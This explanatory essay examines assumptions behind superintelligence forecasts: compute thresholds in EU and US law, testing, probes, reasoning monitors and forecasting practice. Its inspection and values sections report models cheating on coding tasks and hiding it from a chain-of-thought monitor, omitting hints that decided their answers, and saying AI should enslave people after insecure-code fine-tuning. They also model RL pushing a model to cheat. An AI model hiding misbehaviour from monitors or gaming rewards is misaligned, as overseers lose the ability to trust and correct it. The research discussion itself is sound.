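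Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mathematicians already had a weaker version of this conjecture, in which the influence may shrink exponentially as d grows. If someone formalised that version by mistake, Lean would still accept a proof of it. An expert therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and any extra axioms, although these are usually much shorter than the proof. The guarantee also covers only what someone has formalised. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Many had Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, The Next Web reported.

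### Limits that bind any design

Some errors would remain even if the system never made a mistake in its reasoning. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, and λ is the growth rate, the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast range grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, instruments ten times as accurate add 6.6 days to the forecast, and instruments a million times as accurate add about 40. Weather forecasts may gain even less. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for daily forecasts at around two weeks.

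The practical effect depends on λ. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow noticeably, so astronomers can predict them over periods much longer than humans have existed. Averages can also be predictable when details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

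For computationally hard problems, the size of problem that can be solved by trying every option likewise grows only with the logarithm of computing speed. A plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ versions. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ a second would need roughly 40,000 years to try them all, and one a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. A superintelligence would look for shortcuts, but most computer scientists believe that many such problems have no method that is efficient in every case.

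These are mostly limits on the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and good approximate solutions are often much easier to find. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need the provably shortest route. People can also be wrong about which problems are hard. Nobody has proved that breaking the widely used RSA encryption is hard. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight large companies have urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, after recent advances whose details were still unclear.

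Missing facts are a simpler limit. If the only copy of a manuscript burned and nobody had described it, no amount of intelligence will recover its text. If all the observable evidence makes two answers equally likely, no predictor can be right more than half the time. A superintelligence could collect new evidence, and it would probably notice clues in old data that people have missed. But experiments on living things or economies take time, unless accurate enough simulations can replace them.

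### Could it predict or manipulate the world precisely?

Suppose a prediction depends on what ten people will decide, and the best use of all available evidence gives a 70% chance of guessing each decision correctly. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 2.8%. A more intelligent system can't improve on this without more evidence. A superintelligence could therefore foresee a long chain of human choices only if people are much more predictable than this, or if it can watch them very closely. Either might be true, but neither follows from the system's intelligence alone.

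Manipulating events takes less foresight than predicting them. A drone can hold its position without predicting the next gust of wind, because it corrects itself hundreds of times a second. A superintelligence could likewise pursue a result by watching what happens and revising its plan. This works best where feedback is quick and mistakes are reversible. It would be harder to steer an economy, where the figures arrive weeks late, or a rival government with capable AI of its own.

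Broad aims are also much easier to achieve than exact ones. A system that has to persuade ten particular people fails if any one refuses. A system that needs any 51 votes in a chamber of 100 succeeds about 97% of the time if it has a 60% chance with each member and the members decide independently. But legislators influence one another. If a leak revealed the campaign, many could turn against it together, and the chance of success would be far lower than 97%.

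## Which conclusions change if an assumption is wrong?

Laws in the European Union and three American states are based on the assumption that the most capable AI systems are the ones that took the most computation to train. That may stop being true if superintelligence isn't a large pretrained network. Four other common conclusions may also stop being true in that case: that few actors could build it, that there will be time to test it along the way, that people can inspect its reasoning, and that it will start out with human concepts and values.

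### Finding developers by their compute

According to non-binding guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*), and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission relies on computation partly because it didn't think it was feasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

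Computation is also fairly easy to estimate. For an ordinary transformer,

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If we count only the active parameters of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, pretraining took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 3% below the systemic-risk threshold. But the guidelines also count later training and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer threw away, so the real total is probably above it.

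California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, learned from "a broad data set" and can adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks.

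New York and Illinois have followed California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York dropped a clause covering models distilled from frontier models. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 would fall outside all three laws unless its later training took more than nine times as much compute as its pretraining, even though DeepSeek thinks it is only a few months behind the best closed models.

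### What the thresholds miss

Developers can't avoid these laws by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL). California's compute total explicitly includes RL and fine-tuning, and so does the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. The EU guidelines count any computation that directly changes the parameters.

Test-time compute is a bigger gap, because none of these totals include the computation a finished model uses to answer users. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, let it reason a hundred times longer on hard problems, and report the same figure. Distillation is another gap, because the EU guidelines leave out the computation that went into the parent model. A small model can therefore gain much of a large one's ability while its own total stays low.

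A company can also start from somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company then takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. That limit was generous when RL used 5% as much compute as pretraining. Now that RL can use as much compute as pretraining, a company could stay just under the limit and still greatly change what the model can do.

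A fixed threshold goes out of date even if all the assumptions about design are right. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Meanwhile, more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold within months, and noted that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

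Compute thresholds would work much less well if training took very little compute. Steven Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like system comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the EU's lower threshold and a five-thousandth of the American one. Lowering the thresholds that far would cover huge numbers of harmless models. His critic Ryan Greenblatt expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient, which would put them at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would then apply to the first such system, but the American laws still wouldn't.

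The laws allow for some of this. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become dangerous later, and a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. But an official can't assess the capabilities of a model that nobody has reported. The thresholds are useful mainly because large training runs are hard to hide and developers plan them well in advance.

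If a superintelligence learned from experience in a simulated world instead of pretraining, California's legal definition might not cover it, even if it were expensive, because that experience might not count as "a broad data set". The EU definition would be easier to apply because it mentions learning from large amounts of data only as one example, although under the guidelines a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run".

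### How many actors could build it?

The Commission's guidelines give a second formula, based on hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the fraction of that speed it achieves. At half their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 23 days to do 10²⁶ operations. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million, and the developer also has to pay for staff and many failed experiments. Few organisations can afford this, and fewer can get 100,000 chips in one place.

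At the same price, Byrnes's ten chips would cost about $8,400 for two weeks. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he therefore expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what it was running.

His figure applies once the method "is known and developed". Before that, there could be only one capable actor, if one group has found the method and kept it secret. The number might then rise to tens of thousands as soon as somebody published or leaked a few pages of code. If superintelligence needs a data centre, leaking the method would add very few actors, although leaking the trained parameters would still let many people run the system.

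But even on the expensive path, more actors would eventually be able to afford to build a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a $1 billion workload today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If training costs fell at the same rate, the $140 million run would cost as little as Byrnes's in about seven years. The leading laboratories would have newer models by then, and Genewein and colleagues point out that people competing with an adversary may always need the newest ones. If superintelligence resembles today's systems, it is therefore reasonable to expect that few actors will be able to build it at first, but not that this will last.

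### Will there be time to test it on the way?

People who expect gradual progress usually have language models in mind. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will take seven doublings, or 28 months, to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. A laboratory that released a model every two months would have about 14 chances to notice something alarming and respond to it.

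Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, this would happen within one training run of a couple of weeks. He also doubts that anyone would release the early versions, since the developers wouldn't need the revenue and could spend their time improving the system. The public would then get no experience with weaker versions. He thinks a developer with a long lead could go slowly on purpose, but this would gain months at best.

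Even then, developers could save copies of a network during training and test each one. Saving a copy every day of a two-week run would give them 14, about as many as in the example with language models, but they would have a day to study each one instead of two months. A day might be enough to run an automatic set of questions, but it isn't enough to investigate a strange result, fix the cause and check the fix.

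The neural-network and pretraining assumptions don't guarantee gradual progress, however. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research so much that growth becomes hyperbolic. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the present level x. In a simple kind of hyperbolic growth it is proportional to x²:

dx/dt = kx², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

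Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the next two would take six months and three months, and all later doublings would fit into the three months after that. Real growth would hit some obstacle first, as Genewein and colleagues say, but nobody knows where. Forecasters who expect superintelligence to come from language models still need a separate reason to think the feedback will be weak.

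Tests are also less informative if the system keeps learning. Byrnes notes that a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. The same is true of a language model that keeps learning, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for as long as the system is in use.

### Can people inspect its reasoning?

Some methods of inspection need a neural network. One of the simplest is a probe. Researchers record the list of numbers h at some point inside the network while it processes statements that they have labelled true or false, then fit weights w and a constant b so that

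p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They can then apply the probe to new statements. Nothing in this requires a transformer. Researchers could fit a probe to a Mamba model, a world model or even an emulated brain, though they would have to do it again for each system, and perhaps repeatedly for one that keeps learning. For a program without a network there would be no h of this kind, but people could read its rules directly, at least if there weren't too many.

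Probes depend on pretraining because they work when the network represents something that people know how to label. A network that had learned entirely from its own experience might form different concepts from ours, and the most important ones might have no human names. Researchers could still measure everything inside it but would have a harder time interpreting the measurements.

Other methods need readable text. Language models write out their reasoning in words because they learned from human writing, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tried this on a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.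 But when they also penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

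Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. The most useful evidence from 2026 is the estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of very roughly 15 to 40 minutes without writing anything down. If that is right, the model could make a decision that takes a person ten minutes and leave no trace in the text. A plan that takes a person several days would be much harder to keep out of the text. ARC Prize observed that the same model uses its own shorthand. This is less worrying because people can still follow the shorthand, but they might not be able to follow what a later model invents. If developers switch to models that reason in internal vectors, there will be no written reasoning to read, although probes would still work.

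Tests of behaviour don't depend on the system being a neural network or learning from text. A tester can give any system a task and look at the result, whether the system is a transformer, a set of rules or a human emulation. The tester can't tell from the result why the system did well, or whether it would behave the same way if it knew that nobody was testing it. Tests can also easily miss rare failures.

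### Does it inherit human concepts and values?

A network needs some representation of promises, trust and blame to predict the next sentence of a story about a broken promise. A pretrained system therefore starts with a working knowledge of what people care about. Its developers can ask it to be honest without defining honesty, which is an advantage over a system that has learned only from simulated physics.

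The argument is much weaker for values than for concepts, because a system can understand honesty very well without being honest, as a con artist does. Pretraining also teaches the network to predict liars and murderers, and the developer relies on post-training to make it consistently behave like a better person. A brain-like system could also learn human concepts by reading and asking questions, as people do, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to repeat what people say by default, so he thinks its wish to behave decently would have to come from something other than imitation.

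The main objection is that later RL may override whatever the system inherited. Developers often limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If π₀(a) is the earlier probability of an action a, R(a) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

Suppose that a model starts with a one-in-a-million probability of cheating on a task, and that cheating earns 1 more unit of reward than the honest alternative. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of cheating by about 22,000, and the model cheats about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it cheats more than 99% of the time. A model with β = 0.1 also cheats more than 99% of the time if the developer trains it a second time with the penalty measured from the partly trained model. The low starting probability therefore matters when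 RL is light, but hardly at all when RL is heavy and the reward favours cheating.

The formula treats cheating as an isolated habit, but a habit learned in one setting can spread to others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The experiment used fine-tuning on examples, not RL, but it supports the distinction between concepts and values. The model still knew what people consider evil, and seems to have drawn on that knowledge.

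How far RL will push a model toward dishonesty depends on the rewards. An honest mathematician and a dishonest one get the same reward for a correct proof, so a lot of RL on proofs might do little harm. RL on running a business for profit might do more, because deception sometimes increases profit. Forecasters can reasonably assume that a pretrained superintelligence will understand human values, but they need evidence about its later training before assuming that it shares them.

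### How much each conclusion depends on each assumption

In the table, "strong" means the conclusion loses its main support if the assumption is false, and "weak" means it becomes less certain or needs some adjustment. The last column covers the assumption that training a superintelligence takes a very large amount of computation. This assumption is separate from the first two, because a new kind of network could need little computation and a system without pretraining could need an extremely large amount. Forecasters often treat it as part of the first two.

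| Conclusion | Neural network | Pretraining central | Capabilities stated in advance | Accurate work | Expensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can find developers by compute | weak | weak | none | none | strong |
| Few actors can build the first ASI | weak | weak | none | none | strong |
| Progress is gradual enough to test | weak | strong | weak | weak | weak |
| Probes can read its internal states | strong | weak | none | none | none |
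| People can read its reasoning as text | weak | strong | none | none | none |
| People can test its behaviour | none | none | weak | weak | none |
| It starts with human concepts and values | weak | strong | none | none | none |

Only the conclusion about testing behaviour and two practical conclusions hold in every case. Testing gets harder, though, if people don't know which abilities to look for or if the system fails very rarely. The first practical conclusion is that regulators need some way to cover a model because of what it can do, since a fixed compute threshold goes out of date even if the design doesn't change. The second is that developers should prepare their tests before a system seems to need them, because there will be no time afterwards if Byrnes is right, and starting early loses them little if he is wrong.

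## How should forecasters state their working assumptions?

Safety researchers have long had to decide what kind of AI system to plan for, and some have written down their choice. They differ a lot in how precisely they state it, how confident they are, and whether they say what would change their minds.

### Christiano's prosaic AI

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic" AGI, meaning an AGI that can replicate human behaviour but that people build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. His main reason, similar to Sutton's, was that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require researchers to understand thinking.

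Christiano thought even a chance of just over 10% was enough to organise a field around, because people could start work at once on a kind of system they already understood fairly well, and because he expected much of the work to carry over to other kinds. He also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting for more details. If the most likely version of the details has probability p, a researcher who bets on it today will be right with probability p. Knowing the details in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/p times as productive, or four times if p is 25%.

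Christiano's definition is weak because it gives no test for whether an idea is "qualitatively new", so it is hard to say what would have overturned his assumption. The transformer appeared a year later, and people can still disagree about whether it was qualitatively new.

### Two training recipes from 2022

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a strategy called "human feedback on diverse tasks". A company trains a network to predict data and imitate people, then applies reinforcement learning (RL) to many hard tasks, with rewards based on human judgment and other measures of performance. Cotra assumed that this strategy "scales far", meaning that with larger models and harder tasks, but the same overall strategy, it eventually produces systems that can advance science on their own.

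Cotra considered this assumption plausible enough to examine but didn't defend it. She also assumed that companies race ahead and take only obvious precautions. She didn't claim to believe either of these, but used them to show what would happen without further effort. In her story, a company trains one model in one giant run, though she thought slower progress was more likely, with more specialised models that continue to learn while in use.

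Although someone who quotes only the story will easily mistake it for her forecast, a careful reader can see exactly where to disagree with her. She listed methods that would fall outside the recipe, such as rewarding a model for its internal computation instead of its actions. She also claimed that a more realistic story would change her main conclusions only if it changed one of the three assumptions.

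In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) made the narrower assumption that developers would pretrain a single large model and then fine-tune it on computer-based tasks, using RL with a reward function learned from human feedback. They gave no probability for this. They chose this recipe because the leading systems of the time used similar techniques, and because a concrete recipe makes claims about future systems less vague. They expected a similar analysis to apply to several related kinds of RL, so readers can see that, in their view, a switch to one of those would change little in the argument. They also assumed "for the sake of simplicity" that training ends before deployment, and left continual learning to an endnote.

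The two recipes are not independent judgments, so counting them as two experts reaching the same view would count one view twice. In a forum version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo calls the training process "illustrative" and takes the framing from an earlier report by Cotra.

### Amodei's hedge

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI would likely resemble today's language models in form. He added that it might have a different architecture, involve several interacting models or be trained differently. He gave no probability and didn't argue for the claim at length, and it is hard to think of a system that would prove him wrong.

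This barely weakens his essay, because his predictions about medicine and the economy depend on what the system can do, which he describes in much more detail. But it would be a serious problem for anyone who cited him as evidence that tools for inspecting transformers will work on a superintelligence.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

The most complete statement is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where Google DeepMind's researchers base a safety plan on five assumptions:

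- Developers will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
- AI abilities will not stop improving at the human level.
- The timing of highly capable AI is uncertain.
- AI systems that do research could cause progress to accelerate.
- General abilities will grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time.

They define the current paradigm as using large-scale computation and data through learning and search, with better algorithms making both more efficient. The definition includes tools and agent software. Their examples of rival paradigms are emulated people and systems that hardly learn.

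Their evidence mostly concerns the period to 2030. They cite an analysis in which a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's looks feasible by then. Like Sublime, they count the present approach's head start in investment and trained staff as evidence. As a counterpoint, they mention that rising costs make a cheaper paradigm more attractive to investors. They call the evidence "solid" but don't give a probability.

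They also name two developments that would prove the first assumption wrong. Progress could slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous, which would reduce both the danger and the importance of much of their research. Or a new paradigm could replace the current one, which would make many of their plans unsuitable and require them to rethink their approach.

Even here, the word "paradigm" is ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, classify Mamba as a paradigm shift. Under the 2025 definition it isn't one, because a Mamba model still learns from large amounts of data and computation. David Silver's plan to build a superintelligence without human data would also fall within the 2025 paradigm. Two people at Google DeepMind could therefore disagree about whether the paradigm had continued, even if they agreed on every fact about a new system.

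The plan also leaves the new capabilities of a superintelligence to later research, and it uses level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, as an illustration. The first assumption is therefore weak evidence about what an ASI will be like.

Because the researchers gave reasons for their choices, readers can tell when a reason no longer holds. They set aside the risk that a model's goals drift as it learns during use, because models seemed poor at learning new skills in context. As evidence, they cited the ARC-AGI tests, which were designed to be hard for AI, and the limited sequential reasoning of current architectures. Scores on the ARC tests have since risen steeply, and models can get around much of the limit on sequential reasoning by writing out their reasoning. The researchers had recommended monitoring how well models learn in context, and it now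 seems time to reconsider setting the risk aside.

### How earlier assumptions turned out

Nick Bostrom listed several routes to superintelligence in a 2014 article for The Conversation. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain, copy a particular brain, work out intelligence mathematically from first principles, or use brute computational force, for instance with genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. A fifth route was to enhance human intelligence first and let smarter people build the machines. Bostrom didn't claim to know which route would succeed first.

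Today's language models don't fit neatly into any of Bostrom's routes. They use neural networks, which were partly inspired by the brain, and huge amounts of hardware, which he thought could partly substitute for mathematical insight. He also warned that developers could succeed by the brain-inspired and brute-force routes without fully understanding what they were building, which describes language models well. But none of his routes made learning from an enormous body of human writing central.

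| Assumption | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| Christiano: AGI may need no qualitatively new ideas | Progress has come from neural networks and much more computation, though some might count the transformer as a new idea |
| Christiano: such a system would most likely be trained by RL | Pretraining came to dominate first, and RL has recently caught up in its use of computation |
| Cotra: feedback on diverse tasks scales far | The recipe has scaled well, but nobody has shown that it leads to fully autonomous science |
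| Ngo and colleagues: rewards come from human feedback | Partly true, since automatic checks now supply many rewards in mathematics and programming |
| Ngo and colleagues: training ends before deployment | Still broadly true |
| Google DeepMind: the current paradigm continues | Still true by its 2025 definition, though little time has passed |

The broader assumptions have stayed more accurate than the narrower ones. Cotra's recipe was similar to the one Ngo and colleagues described in the same year, but her rewards could include a game's score or whether a program runs without bugs. Her assumption therefore fit the move to automatic checks better than theirs did.

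None of these assumptions has been conclusively tested, because nobody has built an ASI and people disagree about whether anyone has built an AGI. But several people have guessed the direction of the next few years fairly well.

### Why the record gives no reliable base rate

A few past successes are weak evidence that assuming continuity usually works. Suppose someone counts five such assumptions and decides that all five held. Even if they were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. They are not independent, since one recipe draws on the other and all five come from a single decade in which one approach kept improving. If they amount to one case, the count rules out only success rates below 5%.

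The count also depends on what a paradigm shift is. The years since 2016 contain no shifts if the term means abandoning neural networks. They contain three if it covers the transformer, large-scale pretraining on text, and RL on long written reasoning. If shifts of that smaller kind arrived at random at three per decade, the chance of at least one in the next five years would be

1 − e^(−0.3 × 5) ≈ 78%

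A forecaster could cite the same ten years for "paradigm shifts don't happen" and for "expect one soon".

Selection bias makes this worse. People still discuss Christiano's conjecture because it fits what happened, and have mostly forgotten the researchers who expected something else. A fair record would include everyone who made a guess in 2016, but nobody seems to have compiled one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the whole field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how well calibrated its methods are.

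There is a larger collection of predictions about when AI will arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an analysis of 95 such predictions made before 2015, in which experts contradicted one another and did not do recognisably better than non-experts. Many of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away. Forecasts of timing aren't direct evidence about forecasts of design, but these are a reason not to give much weight to an expert's confidence alone.

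### Defaults that nobody states

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes a habit among researchers who see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. When asked directly whether AI algorithms or training might change in important ways before then, many say that of course they might. When asked anything else about the future of AI, they answer as though no such change will happen. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models this way, though the figure appears to be his impression rather than a survey result.

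The cost is a matter of arithmetic. For any conclusion C,

P(C) = P(C | no shift) × P(no shift) + P(C | shift) × P(shift)

where P(C | shift) is the probability of C if a paradigm shift happens. Suppose a researcher thinks that regulators could find every developer of superintelligence with a probability of 90% if it resembles today's models, but only 20% if it doesn't, and gives a shift a 30% chance. The answer should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 69%. A researcher who answers 90% has left out the shift, despite having just said that it was quite possible.

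It is reasonable to plan for language models, since someone has to and researchers can't run experiments on a design that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's plan is also built around the current paradigm, but its readers know this and know when to stop relying on the plan. Forecasters make a mistake when they present a conditional answer as if it were unconditional. A simple way to detect this is to ask them the same question again, supposing that a new kind of system has replaced language models. If they have never thought about the second answer, the first probably assumed language models.

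Byrnes thinks the default also affects politics. Campaigns to slow AI down mostly criticise language models, so researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. If he is right about where superintelligence will come from, these campaigns may help the work he considers most dangerous.

Nearly everything Byrnes concludes depends on his assumption that language models will never reach superintelligence. But he says so near the beginning, admits that he could be wrong, and doesn't want to discourage others from preparing for the possibility that they will.

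### Assuming too little

A forecaster who assumes almost nothing will avoid nearly all these errors, but the forecast will be little help in planning. "Superintelligence will be some kind of computer system" is very likely to be true, but nobody can use it to work out whether to monitor data centres, whether probes will work or whether the system will understand human values. Google DeepMind's researchers say that planning an effective way to reduce the risks would be infeasible without a basic model of how AI will be developed. Ngo and colleagues similarly complain that most earlier arguments that AI could threaten humanity used abstract concepts, often from classical AI, so readers couldn't tell whether the arguments applied to deep learning.

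Bostrom's list helps readers stay open to brain emulation and other routes, but he attached no probabilities, so nobody could have used it to decide where to put most of their effort. A forecaster could fix this by giving each route a probability and reserving some for "something else", which in 2014 would have had to cover much of what happened next.

How much forecasters should assume depends on their conclusion. Probes, for example, can work on any neural network, so assuming that superintelligence will be a transformer would only make an argument about probes more likely to fail.

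### A form with six entries

Forecasters can mostly avoid the problems above by writing down the claim, its definition, the period or system it covers, its probability, the grounds for it, and the evidence that would change it.

How forecasters define a milestone can affect the predicted date more than any of the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later, though many readers would treat the two ideas as one.

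Forecasters should state the period an assumption covers, because its probability changes with the period. Christiano and Cotra both thought that powerful AI was more likely to resemble existing systems if it came soon. The assumption "Superintelligence will be a transformer" might be much less probable for a system built in 2060 than for one built in 2029.

The evidence entry works best when it names something observable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests triggers such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Byrnes gives a good example. He expects that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, and he would have to give up a central premise of his view if one did.

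Here is the form filled in for the first of the assumptions about design.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The first ASI will be based on a neural network. |
| Definition | An ASI is far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. It is based on a neural network if most of its ability to handle new problems lies in a network's trained parameters. It may use exact tools such as a proof checker. A new brain-like algorithm counts if it trains such parameters, but a scanned human brain doesn't. |
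| Period or system | The first system that meets the definition, whenever someone builds it. Later systems are not covered. |
| Probability | About 85%, if anyone builds an ASI. |
| Grounds | Networks lead on almost every general task and are still improving. Systems with a symbolic core have not matched them on general problems. Companies own chips and employ people suited to networks. On the other side, an AI may design the first ASI and choose differently, and all the evidence comes from weaker systems. |
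| Evidence that would change it | Down to about 35% if a system without a network beats the best networks on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Up to about 95% if AI systems that do most AI research keep choosing networks. No change if another kind of network replaces the transformer. |

The 85% is a judgment, built from three guesses. The first is a 93% chance that the first AGI will be based on a neural network. This is above the Metaculus mean of about 85% for deep learning, because networks have done very well since those forecasts and the definition here is broader. The second is a 90% chance that the first ASI will be based on a network if the first AGI is, and the third is a 30% chance if it isn't. Together they give

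0.93 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.30 ≈ 0.86

The second guess matters most and has the least evidence behind it. If it were 70%, the result would be 67%. Studying what AI systems choose when they design other AI systems would therefore improve this forecast more than another comparison of networks with hand-written rules.

The revised figures in the last entry come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1. If a forecaster thinks the success of a system without a network would be ten times as likely if the claim is false, the odds fall to 0.57 to 1, or about 36%. If the forecaster thinks the choices of AI researchers would be three times as likely if the claim is true, the odds rise to 17 to 1, or about 94%. The factors of ten and three are guesses too, but writing them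 down beforehand makes it harder for a forecaster to dismiss an unwelcome result.

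## How are scenarios built on working assumptions?

A form like the one above records a single assumption. Most questions about superintelligence depend on several, so forecasters combine them into scenarios. They can write one detailed story, compare a few contrasting futures, or use a grid to work through combinations of uncertainties.

### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Byrnes contrasts with his own view, is the best-known detailed scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In a forum post announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-author Lifland said the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

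According to the scenario's website, its writers started with the present, wrote the next few months with dates and numbers, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts, and later added a second, more hopeful ending.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He thinks a specific hypothesis is worth working out even if it is unlikely, though a vague account is more likely to be true. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

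The story's early assumptions about design are conventional. Its AI systems are huge neural networks that go through pretraining and post-training, and OpenBrain keeps updating them or partly retraining them. The assumptions become less conventional in 2027, when OpenBrain's models learn almost continuously and start to reason in internal vectors instead of words. A reader who expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of system can identify exactly where they disagree with the story.

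### How the authors graded it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compares the first nine months of its scenario *AI 2027* with what happened. The group's method is to write a concrete trajectory, later check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
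| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

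The 65% depends a lot on the graders' choices. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computation. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the model behind the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

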